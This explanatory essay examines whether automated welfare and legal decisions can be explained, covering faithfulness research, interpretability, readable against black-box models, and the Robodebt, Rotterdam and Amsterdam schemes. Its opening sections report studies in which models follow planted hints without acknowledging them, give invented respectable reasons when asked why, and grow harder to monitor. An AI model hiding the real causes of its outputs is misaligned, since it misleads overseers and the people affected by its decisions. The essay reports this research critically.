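Nobody has a complete record of a model's real reasons, so researchers test its written reasons by planting a cause they know about. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged sample questions so that the right answer was always A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in questions for reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time.

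Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. A separate AI model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. For the five hints that consisted of added text, it found an acknowledgement in 69.7 percent of 10,276 influenced cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

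A second method searched for telltale phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges. Its results were often very different.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by the AI judge | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
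| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the professor's row probably arises because the phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while the AI judge looked for an acknowledgment that the answer depended on the professor's view. A percentage for "faithfulness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the term was defined. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, nearly twice Chen's figure, and Young's hints were more explicit.

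Case files can contain real equivalents of the first two hints in the table. An appeal file includes the agency's earlier decision, and a caseworker may have noted that she thinks the claimant is lying. If a model gives either of these too much weight, its written reasoning may not show it.

The claimant would usually see even less than Young's judge did, because an agency would send her only the final answer and not the working. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the working mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. In a companion analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young found that in 11.8 percent of the cases where a model followed a misleading hint, neither the working nor the final answer acknowledged it. An agency that keeps only the final answer therefore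 discards much of the evidence about how the model reached its result.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into models' written working to test whether the answers would change. For example, they asked three models to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and Einstein appeared in over 99 percent of the lists. They then added a sentence at the start of a model's working, as if the model had written it, which said to avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. Across 50 such requests, the share of lists with the expected item fell to between 7 and 44 percent, depending on the model and the wording. This is good evidence that written working affects the answer.

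Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. When the planted reason was fairly sensible, the three models gave it in 14, 35 and 71 percent of cases. When it was an outburst of hatred for humans, they gave it in 1, 5 and 18 percent. Most other replies gave a different, respectable reason, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. The researchers counted a reply as disclosure only if it repeated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, so these are low estimates. Still, an agency that asks a model to explain a past decision may well receive an invented reason.

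These percentages should not be applied directly to welfare decisions, because planted hints are cruder than anything in most real files and exam questions have one right answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) comes closer by using simulated hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Its method looks for applicant characteristics that shift a model's decisions by more than chance would explain, then sets aside those the model's reasoning mentions. In the hiring task, some characteristics remained, and a person reading the reasoning would have missed their influence.

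A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Reading the computation itself

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a network produce its output. One obstacle is that a single unit, or neuron, often responds to seemingly unrelated things. Researchers have therefore trained a second network to represent the first one's activity as a combination of patterns, called features. There are many more features than neurons, but only a few are active at once. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. To trace an answer, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and follow the largest contributions from the prompt to the output. A group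 of connected features that does a particular job is called a circuit.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". A second route linked "Dallas" to "Austin" without using the Texas features. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had shown that the answer depended on an intermediate step that the model never wrote down.

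However, the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even the successful traces covered only a fraction of the computation, and they relied on the second network, which only approximates the model. Interpreting a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours, and a welfare file can run to hundreds of pages.

Some researchers now think the second network is unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description based on a model's own neurons can be as compact as one based on learned features, and they built a tool that traces circuits through neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that people can already understand most neurons. Cammarata counts the two directions in which a neuron can push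 as separate "poles". In one open language model, about 90 percent of poles seemed to have one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. The history of some neurons explained their apparent mixtures of jobs. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits of neurons preliminary.

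The next month, Anthropic published related evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron adds "John" both when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the Gospel writer, so it makes the same contribution for unrelated inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

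These findings weaken the claim that the inside of a network is unreadable, but a clear label for every neuron would not explain a decision. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested short descriptions of neurons by switching a neuron off and replacing it with behaviour simulated from its description. The simulation repaired 73 percent of the damage that it could in principle have repaired, so the descriptions missed about a quarter of what mattered. The same study found that a model could lose the weakest 92.2 percent of its neuron activations with a 2.9 percent rise in prediction error. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models at the same rise in error and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as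 many for each piece of text as the smallest. A full trace may therefore get longer as models grow, even if every entry in it is readable.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to the systems an agency would use. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished designs, though some of the work probably carries over. An agency that rents such a model would need the supplier to do the tracing. These studies also examined networks trained on text, so they are weak evidence about the network that scores claims from 300 columns of data.

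Two of the main research teams have turned away from complete explanations. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported that Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's reasoning leaves out. Partial traces may be enough for that work, but courts should not plan on receiving complete ones soon.

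### What a court would gain from a correct trace

Suppose an expert could nevertheless give the court a complete and correct trace of how the model processed the claimant's case. It shows that the shared account and her surname both pushed the model towards "suspend". Equality law makes some causes of a decision unlawful, and the agency's letter would never have revealed her surname's influence. The trace might also show a mistake, such as the model treating her landlord's account number as hers.

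The trace would help much less in deciding whether the suspension was right. Like a SHAP value, it would leave open whether the statute makes the shared account a ground for suspension and whether two claims really share one. No trace could settle how much a shared account ought to count.

An incomplete trace is also better for proving that an unlawful influence exists than for ruling one out, because the surname could act through the part nobody has explained. If the expert already suspects the surname, it is often easier to change it, run the file again many times and compare the results, much as reporters did with Rotterdam's model. A trace is most useful for finding influences that nobody thought to test. If it led to her postcode, the court would need figures for all claimants to decide whether the agency had discriminated indirectly.

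### Judging the reasons on their merits

One can argue that the causes of a decision do not matter if the stated reasons are sound. An appeal court reviews the law, facts and logic in a judge's opinion. It does not investigate how she reached her decision, even though people often misreport why they made a choice and, in many courts, a clerk wrote the first draft. If the reasoning is sound, the judgment usually stands. Brożek's and Slosser's proposals apply much the same standard to machines. By that standard, a model's letter can be correct even if the model followed a hint to write it.

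*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses a language model to translate the eligibility rules of CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, into formal logic. A solver then checks whether the explanation sent to an applicant is consistent with those rules. If a letter refused a family because of an income that the rules allow, the solver could detect the contradiction without anyone examining the inside of the model that wrote the letter. The translation may contain errors, but once lawyers correct them, the corrections apply to every case. The solver cannot verify that the letter states the family's income correctly.

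Merits review works best where the law allows only one right answer. If an applicant's income is over the limit, the refusal is lawful whatever led the model to suggest it. The regulation on shared accounts, however, allows a suspension without requiring one, so a capable model could write equally sound letters suspending the claimant's payments or continuing them. A judge who reads only the suspension letter cannot tell why this claimant received it when someone with the same facts did not. A sound letter does not justify the suspension if her surname decided the outcome.

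The comparison with judicial opinions also overlooks how writing reasons affects the judge. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: better decisions, due process, respect for the people involved as agents, and greater authority for the decision-maker. They argue that the practice works largely by restraining human judgement, partly because judges know that colleagues and higher courts will read what they write. They conclude that machine explanations serve only to increase the decision-maker's authority, because a model has no reputation to protect. They consider this dangerous because a persuasive explanation can win acceptance for a bad decision.

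Their objection on due process has weakened since 2023. They doubted that software could produce what lawyers recognise as an explanation, but language models now do so easily. A claimant can respond to a letter about a shared account whether a person or a model drafted it. The worry about persuasion has grown because models can produce such explanations so easily, and the experiments with planted reasons suggest that the most respectable explanation may appear when the real cause is least acceptable.

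A model's text can still become a public body's legal reasons if an official actually adopts it. She would have to check the account numbers, consider continuing the payments, and be prepared to treat the next claimant with a shared account the same way. The model's role is then close to that of a judge's clerk. If she signs whatever the model produces, the reasons have not constrained anyone's decision. An agency could test how well its letters explain its decisions by having the model argue for the opposite result in a sample of files. If both letters pass legal review, neither explains the choice between the two results, and the agency has to compare its decisions across claimants.

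## Would a simple model remove the problem?

If people could read an agency's model, the agency would not need SHAP values, circuit traces or a language model's account of itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that agencies and courts should use readable models for decisions as serious as bail or parole. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks a separate explanation of a black box is a poor substitute. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation alone.

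### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must predict less well when the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past arrests. Many people assume this trade-off exists, which would mean that an agency using a readable model investigated more honest claimants or missed more fraud. The best-known chart of the trade-off came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and had no units on its axes and no data behind it. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by 1 percent at most. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data.

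Simple models can often keep up because data seldom single out one best model. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. If L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the model with the lowest error, the "Rashomon set" contains every model for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a small allowance, such as one percentage point. When this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model short enough to read. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues argued in 2023 that this is more likely when outcomes are noisy. Rearrest is a noisy outcome because it depends on later events that no column records. Still, nobody can be sure that a good simple model exists for a particular task without looking for one.

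The search is a hard computing problem. An algorithm called CORELS looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set at 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical proofs to discard large groups of lists at once. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it needed less than a minute to find this list:

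1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, the commercial score in the *Loomis* case. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS draws on 137 questions, including whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail, and produces scores from 1 to 10. Yet the list and COMPAS made similar numbers of each kind of mistake on the Broward County data. Clerical errors are also less likely with the list. If clerks got 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries would contain a mistake, compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries. A judge can also see what the list leaves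 out, whereas Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

However, COMPAS is an imperfect proxy for a deep network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison shows that a long questionnaire added no measurable accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about models that are complex as well as secret.

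The list itself is also open to objection, because it uses only age and sex to predict that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested. Anyone can see and dispute this rule, but a court would still have to decide whether it is lawful.

The Rashomon effect creates a further difficulty because two equally accurate models can disagree about particular people, as Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun showed with recidivism data in 2020. An agency that picks the simplest of these models is therefore also deciding some people's cases by that choice, and the model's simplicity is a weak reason to give them for the decision.

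### How simple and complex models have compared

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS against simpler methods in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). On the Broward County data, COMPAS was correct for 65.4 percent of defendants. A logistic regression that used only age and number of previous convictions was correct for 66.8 percent, and a more flexible model that used seven facts about each defendant was correct for 65.2 percent. None of these results is impressive, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 55 percent.

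Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online to predict from short descriptions whether defendants would reoffend, and their predictions were right 62 percent of the time. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment with similar results, but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The algorithms' advantage was larger when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such quick feedback. Statistical prediction can therefore be useful even if complex models improve on simple ones only slightly.

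A larger test, the Fragile Families Challenge, gave 160 research teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers, Matthew Salganik and colleagues, reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They scored each entry on families it had not seen, using

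R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. They barely beat a regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or a close proxy.

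*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare between outcomes, partly because some outcomes are much rarer than others. Only 6 percent of the families in the training data had been evicted, for example. A few thousand families is also a small sample for deep learning, so an agency with millions of claims might gain more from a complex model. But more cases would not help if the data omit the events that decide the outcome. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the same study to learn why their lives had been so hard to predict, and concluded that the reasons may apply broadly.

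Recent tests on data in tables are less favourable to simple models. In 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. On datasets with up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed in 2.8 seconds a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. In TabArena, a benchmark that Nick Erickson and colleagues released the same year, boosted trees, the type of model Rotterdam used, remained strong, and deep networks matched them when given enough computing time.

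These benchmarks combine datasets from many fields, so they don't show how the methods would perform on welfare claims. A method can also top a ranking by beating the others often but by small margins. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 checks find a problem when a points table chooses the claims, and 310 do when a neural network chooses them. The agency would have to decide whether finding ten more problems justifies using a rule that nobody can read.

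Complex models clearly outperform simple ones on images, speech and free text. Unlike a column headed "age", a single pixel or fragment of sound means nothing by itself, so the software has to build up its own patterns. A points table could not transcribe a recorded hearing or match a face to a passport. Text can also contain information that tables lack. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 could predict the writers' education about as well as expert assessments did, or better. The study did not identify what in the essays made this possible.

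A model's accuracy can be misleading. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" on some images, which described the X-ray machine rather than the patient. An agency can limit this risk by using a black-box model only to extract facts, such as an account number in a scanned letter. An official can then check these facts against the page before entering them in a readable model.

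### Robodebt: a rule anyone could follow

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a simple calculation that did not follow the law. The government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not prove that the reported income was correct, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and recalculated the benefit. But the law based the benefit on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

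Suppose, to simplify, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A student works for half the year, earning $1,200 a fortnight, and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and correctly receives $500 each time. Her annual income of $15,600 averages $600 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be

500 − 0.5 × (600 − 150) = $275

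The system would calculate that the government had overpaid her by $225 thirteen times and demand $2,925 from her, though she owed nothing. Students were especially exposed to this error because, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes, Australia's academic and tax years do not coincide.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people (Carney, 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Average income does not show what someone earned in a given fortnight, so the government had no proof of the debts and unlawfully left people to disprove them. Some recipients went without food, and some died by suicide (SBS News, 2026, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*). In June 2026 a judge approved $475 million in further compensation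 for about 125,000 people, and the total cost to the government has passed $2.4 billion.

Officials could read Robodebt's averaging rule throughout the scheme, and their departments already held data showing that many recipients had irregular incomes. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) examined how officials had put aside concerns about the scheme's legality. Outsiders also understood the method. The report found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averages as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

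Carney, who then sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal did not routinely publish such decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them.

The rule's simplicity did help once a case reached the Federal Court, where lawyers could show the error with payslips and arithmetic. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the failures "should have been obvious" to senior officials (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*). In the settlement judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the court referred to a "fiasco in public administration" and to the failure of ministers and officials to find out that the scheme was unlawful. Carney cites the social policy scholar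 Paul Henman, who blames Robodebt on a public service too eager to please ministers rather than on technology.

### Rotterdam: a black box with visible faults

Rotterdam's fraud model, which used 500 decision trees, was too complex to read and also worked badly. When the city chose recipients at random, about 21 percent had broken a rule. Lighthouse Reports found that the city's own evaluation rated the model only 50 percent better than random selection. If that refers to violations found per investigation, the model would have led to about 32 finds in every 100 investigations, compared with 21 under random selection.

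In the reporters' tests, the model was 2.2 times as likely to flag someone with poor Dutch as someone with good Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as someone with the opposite characteristics. The city did not release the investigators' findings for these people, so the reporters could not show whom the model flagged wrongly.

Being flagged could have serious consequences. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says that the city investigated thousands of recipients with high scores and that hundreds lost their benefits. During one home visit, investigators went through a mother's laundry and counted toothbrushes, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which republished the reporters' account.

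Several of the faults were in the data, where people could have found them without tracing any of the model's decision trees. The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations. Only 52 concerned people under 27, when about 880 would have matched their share of recipients, yet age was the most important factor in the score. The training data put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud in the same category. One field recorded any caseworker comment as 1 and a blank as 0, so praise counted the same as criticism. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the city could have recognised the bias in advance by examining the categories it used.

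A simple model trained on the same data could have had the same faults, but some would have been easier to notice. An official reading a points table would probably have questioned a line that added two points because a caseworker had written something. The trees also hid how the facts worked together. They could apply different tests to men and women, so being male might raise one person's score and lower another's.

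In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concluded in *gekleurde technologie* that recipients could not clearly see what part the algorithm played in their selection. The city suspended the model later that year.

### Amsterdam: a readable model with safeguards

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, which it built to select welfare applications for investigation. It used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each fact and adds up the results. With p as the score, its basic form is

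log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Each f is a curve that an official can print and inspect, for example to see how the score changes with an applicant's assets. Some versions add terms for pairs of facts. Smart Check used 15 facts, none of them gender or nationality. The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights and trained staff not to trust it too readily. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, three employees handled a flagged case before any decision.

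Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on past ones and had staff re-examine those it flagged. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and how the two groups compare depends on the measure of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
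| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests that a flag was less reliable for Dutch ones. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, correcting one of these gaps generally widens another. Amsterdam chose the second row, but the curves cannot show which gap matters most, because that depends on who should bear the burden of mistaken investigations.

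To close that gap, the city retrained the model with different weights on past cases. It gave more weight to cases that had deserved investigation if the applicant had a Western nationality, and to cases that had not if the applicant had another nationality. It gave the remaining cases less weight. The gap almost disappeared on the old applications, but it reversed in a live pilot in mid-2023, when the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. The model led to more investigations, although the city had hoped for fewer, and was hardly better than staff at finding applications that deserved one. The city dropped the project that November.

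Part of the explanation may be that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas staff normally flagged about 7 percent of applications, so a threshold of 0.56 would flag too many people. That does not explain why the bias reversed. Nobody could have predicted the reversal from the formula alone, because a model's errors also depend on who applies. The city discovered the change by counting errors, which it could have done with a black-box model too.

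Amsterdam was unusually open with reporters, giving them its code and documents and running their tests on data it could not legally share. But the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The public register, last updated in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

Some objections would have applied however well the model performed. Braun, Geiger and Guo report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, was appalled to learn that it planned to score every welfare application. Making the ranking easier to understand would do little to satisfy someone who thinks the state should not rank poor people by suspicion.

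### Should agencies have to try a simple model first?

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black-box model if an interpretable one performs as well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would have been useful in Rotterdam, where the audit office found that nobody evaluated whether algorithms did better than older methods. The city's model barely beat random selection, and the city might have rejected it after comparing it with a points table.

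Such a comparison is only as reliable as the outcomes it uses. If past investigators were harsher on migrants, two models can match their findings equally well and be equally unfair. Rudin's rule would not have stopped Robodebt either, because its model was already very simple.

Agencies also worry that people will game a rule they can read, a concern the Dutch government had about SyRI. Rudin replies that a good score should reward real improvement, as when someone becomes more creditworthy by paying off debts. This reply works less well for fraud, because a dishonest claimant who learns that a shared account counts four points against them can open a second account without becoming any more honest. An agency may therefore build a readable model and show it only to auditors and courts. The claimant then gains little directly from the model's simplicity.

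A person who can see the points table behind a decision can redo the sum, correct a wrong entry and challenge a line that has no basis in the statute. She could do less with a deep network. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that being able to check a decision this way helps in court. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the inquiry into the scheme also warned that more complex AI would make it harder to work out where and how a failure arose. But the Australian government abandoned Robodebt's mistake only after about three years of public criticism, even though critics could explain it in a sentence. A readable rule makes an error easier to prove, but someone with the power to stop the agency still has to act on the proof.

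## How do societies come to accept human-made tools for making sense of the world?

Most people who rely on an unemployment rate, an exam grade or a blood test could not check it themselves. All three are human-made tools that turn events into facts others can act on, and anyone who doubts one can ask somebody to defend its terms. A statistics office, for instance, can explain why it counts a person who worked for one hour last week as employed. Hardly anyone asks, so acceptance must rest on something other than understanding. Historians and sociologists have offered several explanations, and by most of them a deep network has some of the features that made older tools acceptable but lacks others.

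### Fixed rules in place of trusted people

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that public bodies adopt strict numerical methods mainly when outsiders distrust them. He called the authority they gain this way mechanical objectivity, because it comes from following fixed rules instead of personal judgement. People can easily accuse unelected officials of favouritism, but officials who followed a rule can answer that it would have given anyone the same result. Experts who are already trusted need this defence less. Porter noted that even high-energy physicists judge new results largely by what they know of one another.

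British actuaries in the nineteenth century had that kind of standing. Some insurance companies were collecting premiums and then failing, so Parliament asked how the government could recognise a sound one. A review of Porter's book on the blog Surfing Complexity quotes the actuaries' warning that uniform rules of calculation might yield "uniform errors". They insisted that soundness was a matter of judgement. One of them, Charles Ansell, feared that the government would appoint a brilliant young mathematician with no experience of insurance. The actuaries also wanted to spare the public unnecessary alarm (Jerome Ravetz, *In Numbers We Trust*, Issues in Science and Technology, 1997). They kept standard methods out. After the Albert, a large insurer, collapsed in 1869, Parliament made companies publish accounts but still left the method of valuation to their actuaries.

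The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, was more exposed because Congress paid for its projects and rivals attacked them. It came to defend each project by showing that the benefits exceeded the costs, and a 1936 statute required this for flood control. With benefits Bₜ and costs Cₜ in year t, and an interest rate r, the modern form of the test is

[Σ Bₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ] / [Σ Cₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ] > 1

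A dam that costs $100 million now and prevents $5 million of flood damage a year for 50 years would have a benefit-cost ratio of 1.29 at 3 percent interest, but 0.91 at 5 percent. The choice of interest rate therefore determines whether the dam's benefits exceed its costs. Such choices left plenty of room for politics. During the New Deal, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, a rival agency responsible for irrigation, produced competing analyses that suited their own missions, and large and small farmers exploited the differences. These disputes pushed officials to write increasingly detailed standard methods.

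A deep network fits part of Porter's account. It applies the same weights to every claim, and a caseworker cannot change them to favor a relative. But an opponent of the dam can point to the 3 percent and ask who chose it, while an opponent of the network finds no such line in the calculation and has to challenge the training data or the people who built the model. The Corps sometimes faced this kind of challenge too. When railway companies opposed a waterway, the argument tended to move from the figures to the quality of the experts behind them.

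### Agreeing on what to count

*The Sociology of Quantification* (Diaz-Bone and Didier, 2016) treats the statistician and historian Alain Desrosières as the most important influence on its field. He wrote that "to quantify is to invent a convention and then to measure." A convention here is an agreement about what to treat as the same. Suppose that of 100 adults, 90 have jobs, six are jobless and looking for work, and four want work but have given up looking. The usual definition of unemployment leaves out the last four, so the rate is 6/96, or 6.25 percent. If statisticians counted them, the rate would be 10 percent, and the arithmetic would be just as correct. Desrosières held that statistics are real as well as conventional, because a government that raises benefits when the rate passes 8 percent would raise them under the second definition but not the first.

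He reached this view partly through his job at INSEE, the French national statistics office, which asked him in the 1970s to help revise its occupational categories. Desrosières (2011), in *The Economics of Convention and Statistics*, recalls that colleagues had already studied the history of France's industrial categories. Since the eighteenth century, officials had grouped firms first by raw material, then by production technique, and finally by the products' use. Jean Porte had drawn up the occupational categories in the early 1950s, defining some groups by general criteria and others by resemblance to typical cases. This mix of methods annoyed theorists, but census officials, social scientists and market researchers all used the categories.

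People stop noticing a convention partly because it is so widely used. *Replications in quantitative and qualitative methods* (2019) borrows Desrosières's phrases "tools of proof" and "tools of government" to make the point that researchers use figures as evidence and officials use the same figures to govern, so neither group has much reason to question them.

Porte's typical cases also weaken the contrast between statistics and deep learning, because sorting people by resemblance is closer to what a network does than to applying a written rule. Still, a clerk classifying a foreman could compare him with a typical technician and a typical labourer, and a trade union could dispute the choice. The network, by contrast, makes its comparisons across combinations of 300 unnamed entries.

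People did choose some of the network's categories. They selected the 300 entries and defined an "incorrect" claim as one that a past investigator had marked as incorrect. These are conventions in Desrosières's sense, and the agency can defend or change them. Nobody chose the patterns that training built between the entries and the label. The chosen categories can mislead as well. Desrosières describes work by Bénédicte Reynaud, who found that French pay surveys took their categories from collective agreements between employers and unions. The surveys therefore "rediscovered" the way managers had already organised the jobs. Similarly, a network trained on investigators' findings can reproduce their past suspicions.

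### Putting unlike things on one scale

A single score also requires people to accept that different things are comparable. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. Once a planner has expressed farmland, drowned villages and electricity in dollars, she can add them up, and a gain in one can make up for a loss of another. *A Sociology of Quantification* (Espeland and Stevens, 2008) observes that governments and the public had increasingly demanded such numbers over the previous thirty years.

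People sometimes refuse to have what they value measured on a common scale. The Bureau of Reclamation's proposed Orme Dam in Arizona would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation. Espeland's book *The Struggle for Water* (1998) describes how planners scored the alternatives on their costs and effects, including effects on the Yavapai people who lived there. The Yavapai answered that no sum of money was equivalent to their land. They voted against selling it and marched to Phoenix, and in 1981 the government dropped the dam.

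Anyone can see how a points table puts different facts on a common scale, a process called commensuration. In the welfare agency's table, one shared bank account counts as much as two recent changes of address. A claimant's lawyer can call that weighting absurd, or argue that moving house should not count at all. In a deep network, the effect of a move depends on the other data about the claimant, so there is no single weight for a legislature to approve or a claimant to reject.

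Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers?*, note that indices, ratings and other combined measures often circulate far from the people who made them and may look more precise than they are. An investigator who receives a score of 0.83 for one claim and 0.81 for another will probably open the higher-scoring file first, although the difference may mean nothing.

### How a method stops being questioned

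The sociologist Bruno Latour used "black box" for any fact or machine that people rely on without asking how it works, even if an expert could explain it. He was interested in closure, the point at which a dispute about a method ends, as the dispute over DNA profiling in the courts largely did. In his account, a claim becomes hard to question when many others have built their own work on it, because a doubter then has to challenge all of that work too.

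His best-known case is Louis Pasteur. In 1881 Pasteur vaccinated 24 sheep against anthrax on a farm at Pouilly-le-Fort, left another 24 unvaccinated, infected them all and predicted which would die. The unvaccinated sheep died and nearly all the others lived. Vets, farmers and public health reformers then adapted their practices to Pasteur's work on microbes. The historian Gerald Geison later found from Pasteur's notebooks that the vaccine was not the type he had let people believe it was, so the spectators had accepted the result without a correct account of the method.

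This suggests that people can accept something that works before they know how it works, which seems encouraging for black-box models. But the spectators' beliefs had no effect on whether a sheep lived or died. When a network flags a claim, the agency relies on an investigator to find out whether the flag was right, and the investigator may know about the score and look harder because of it.

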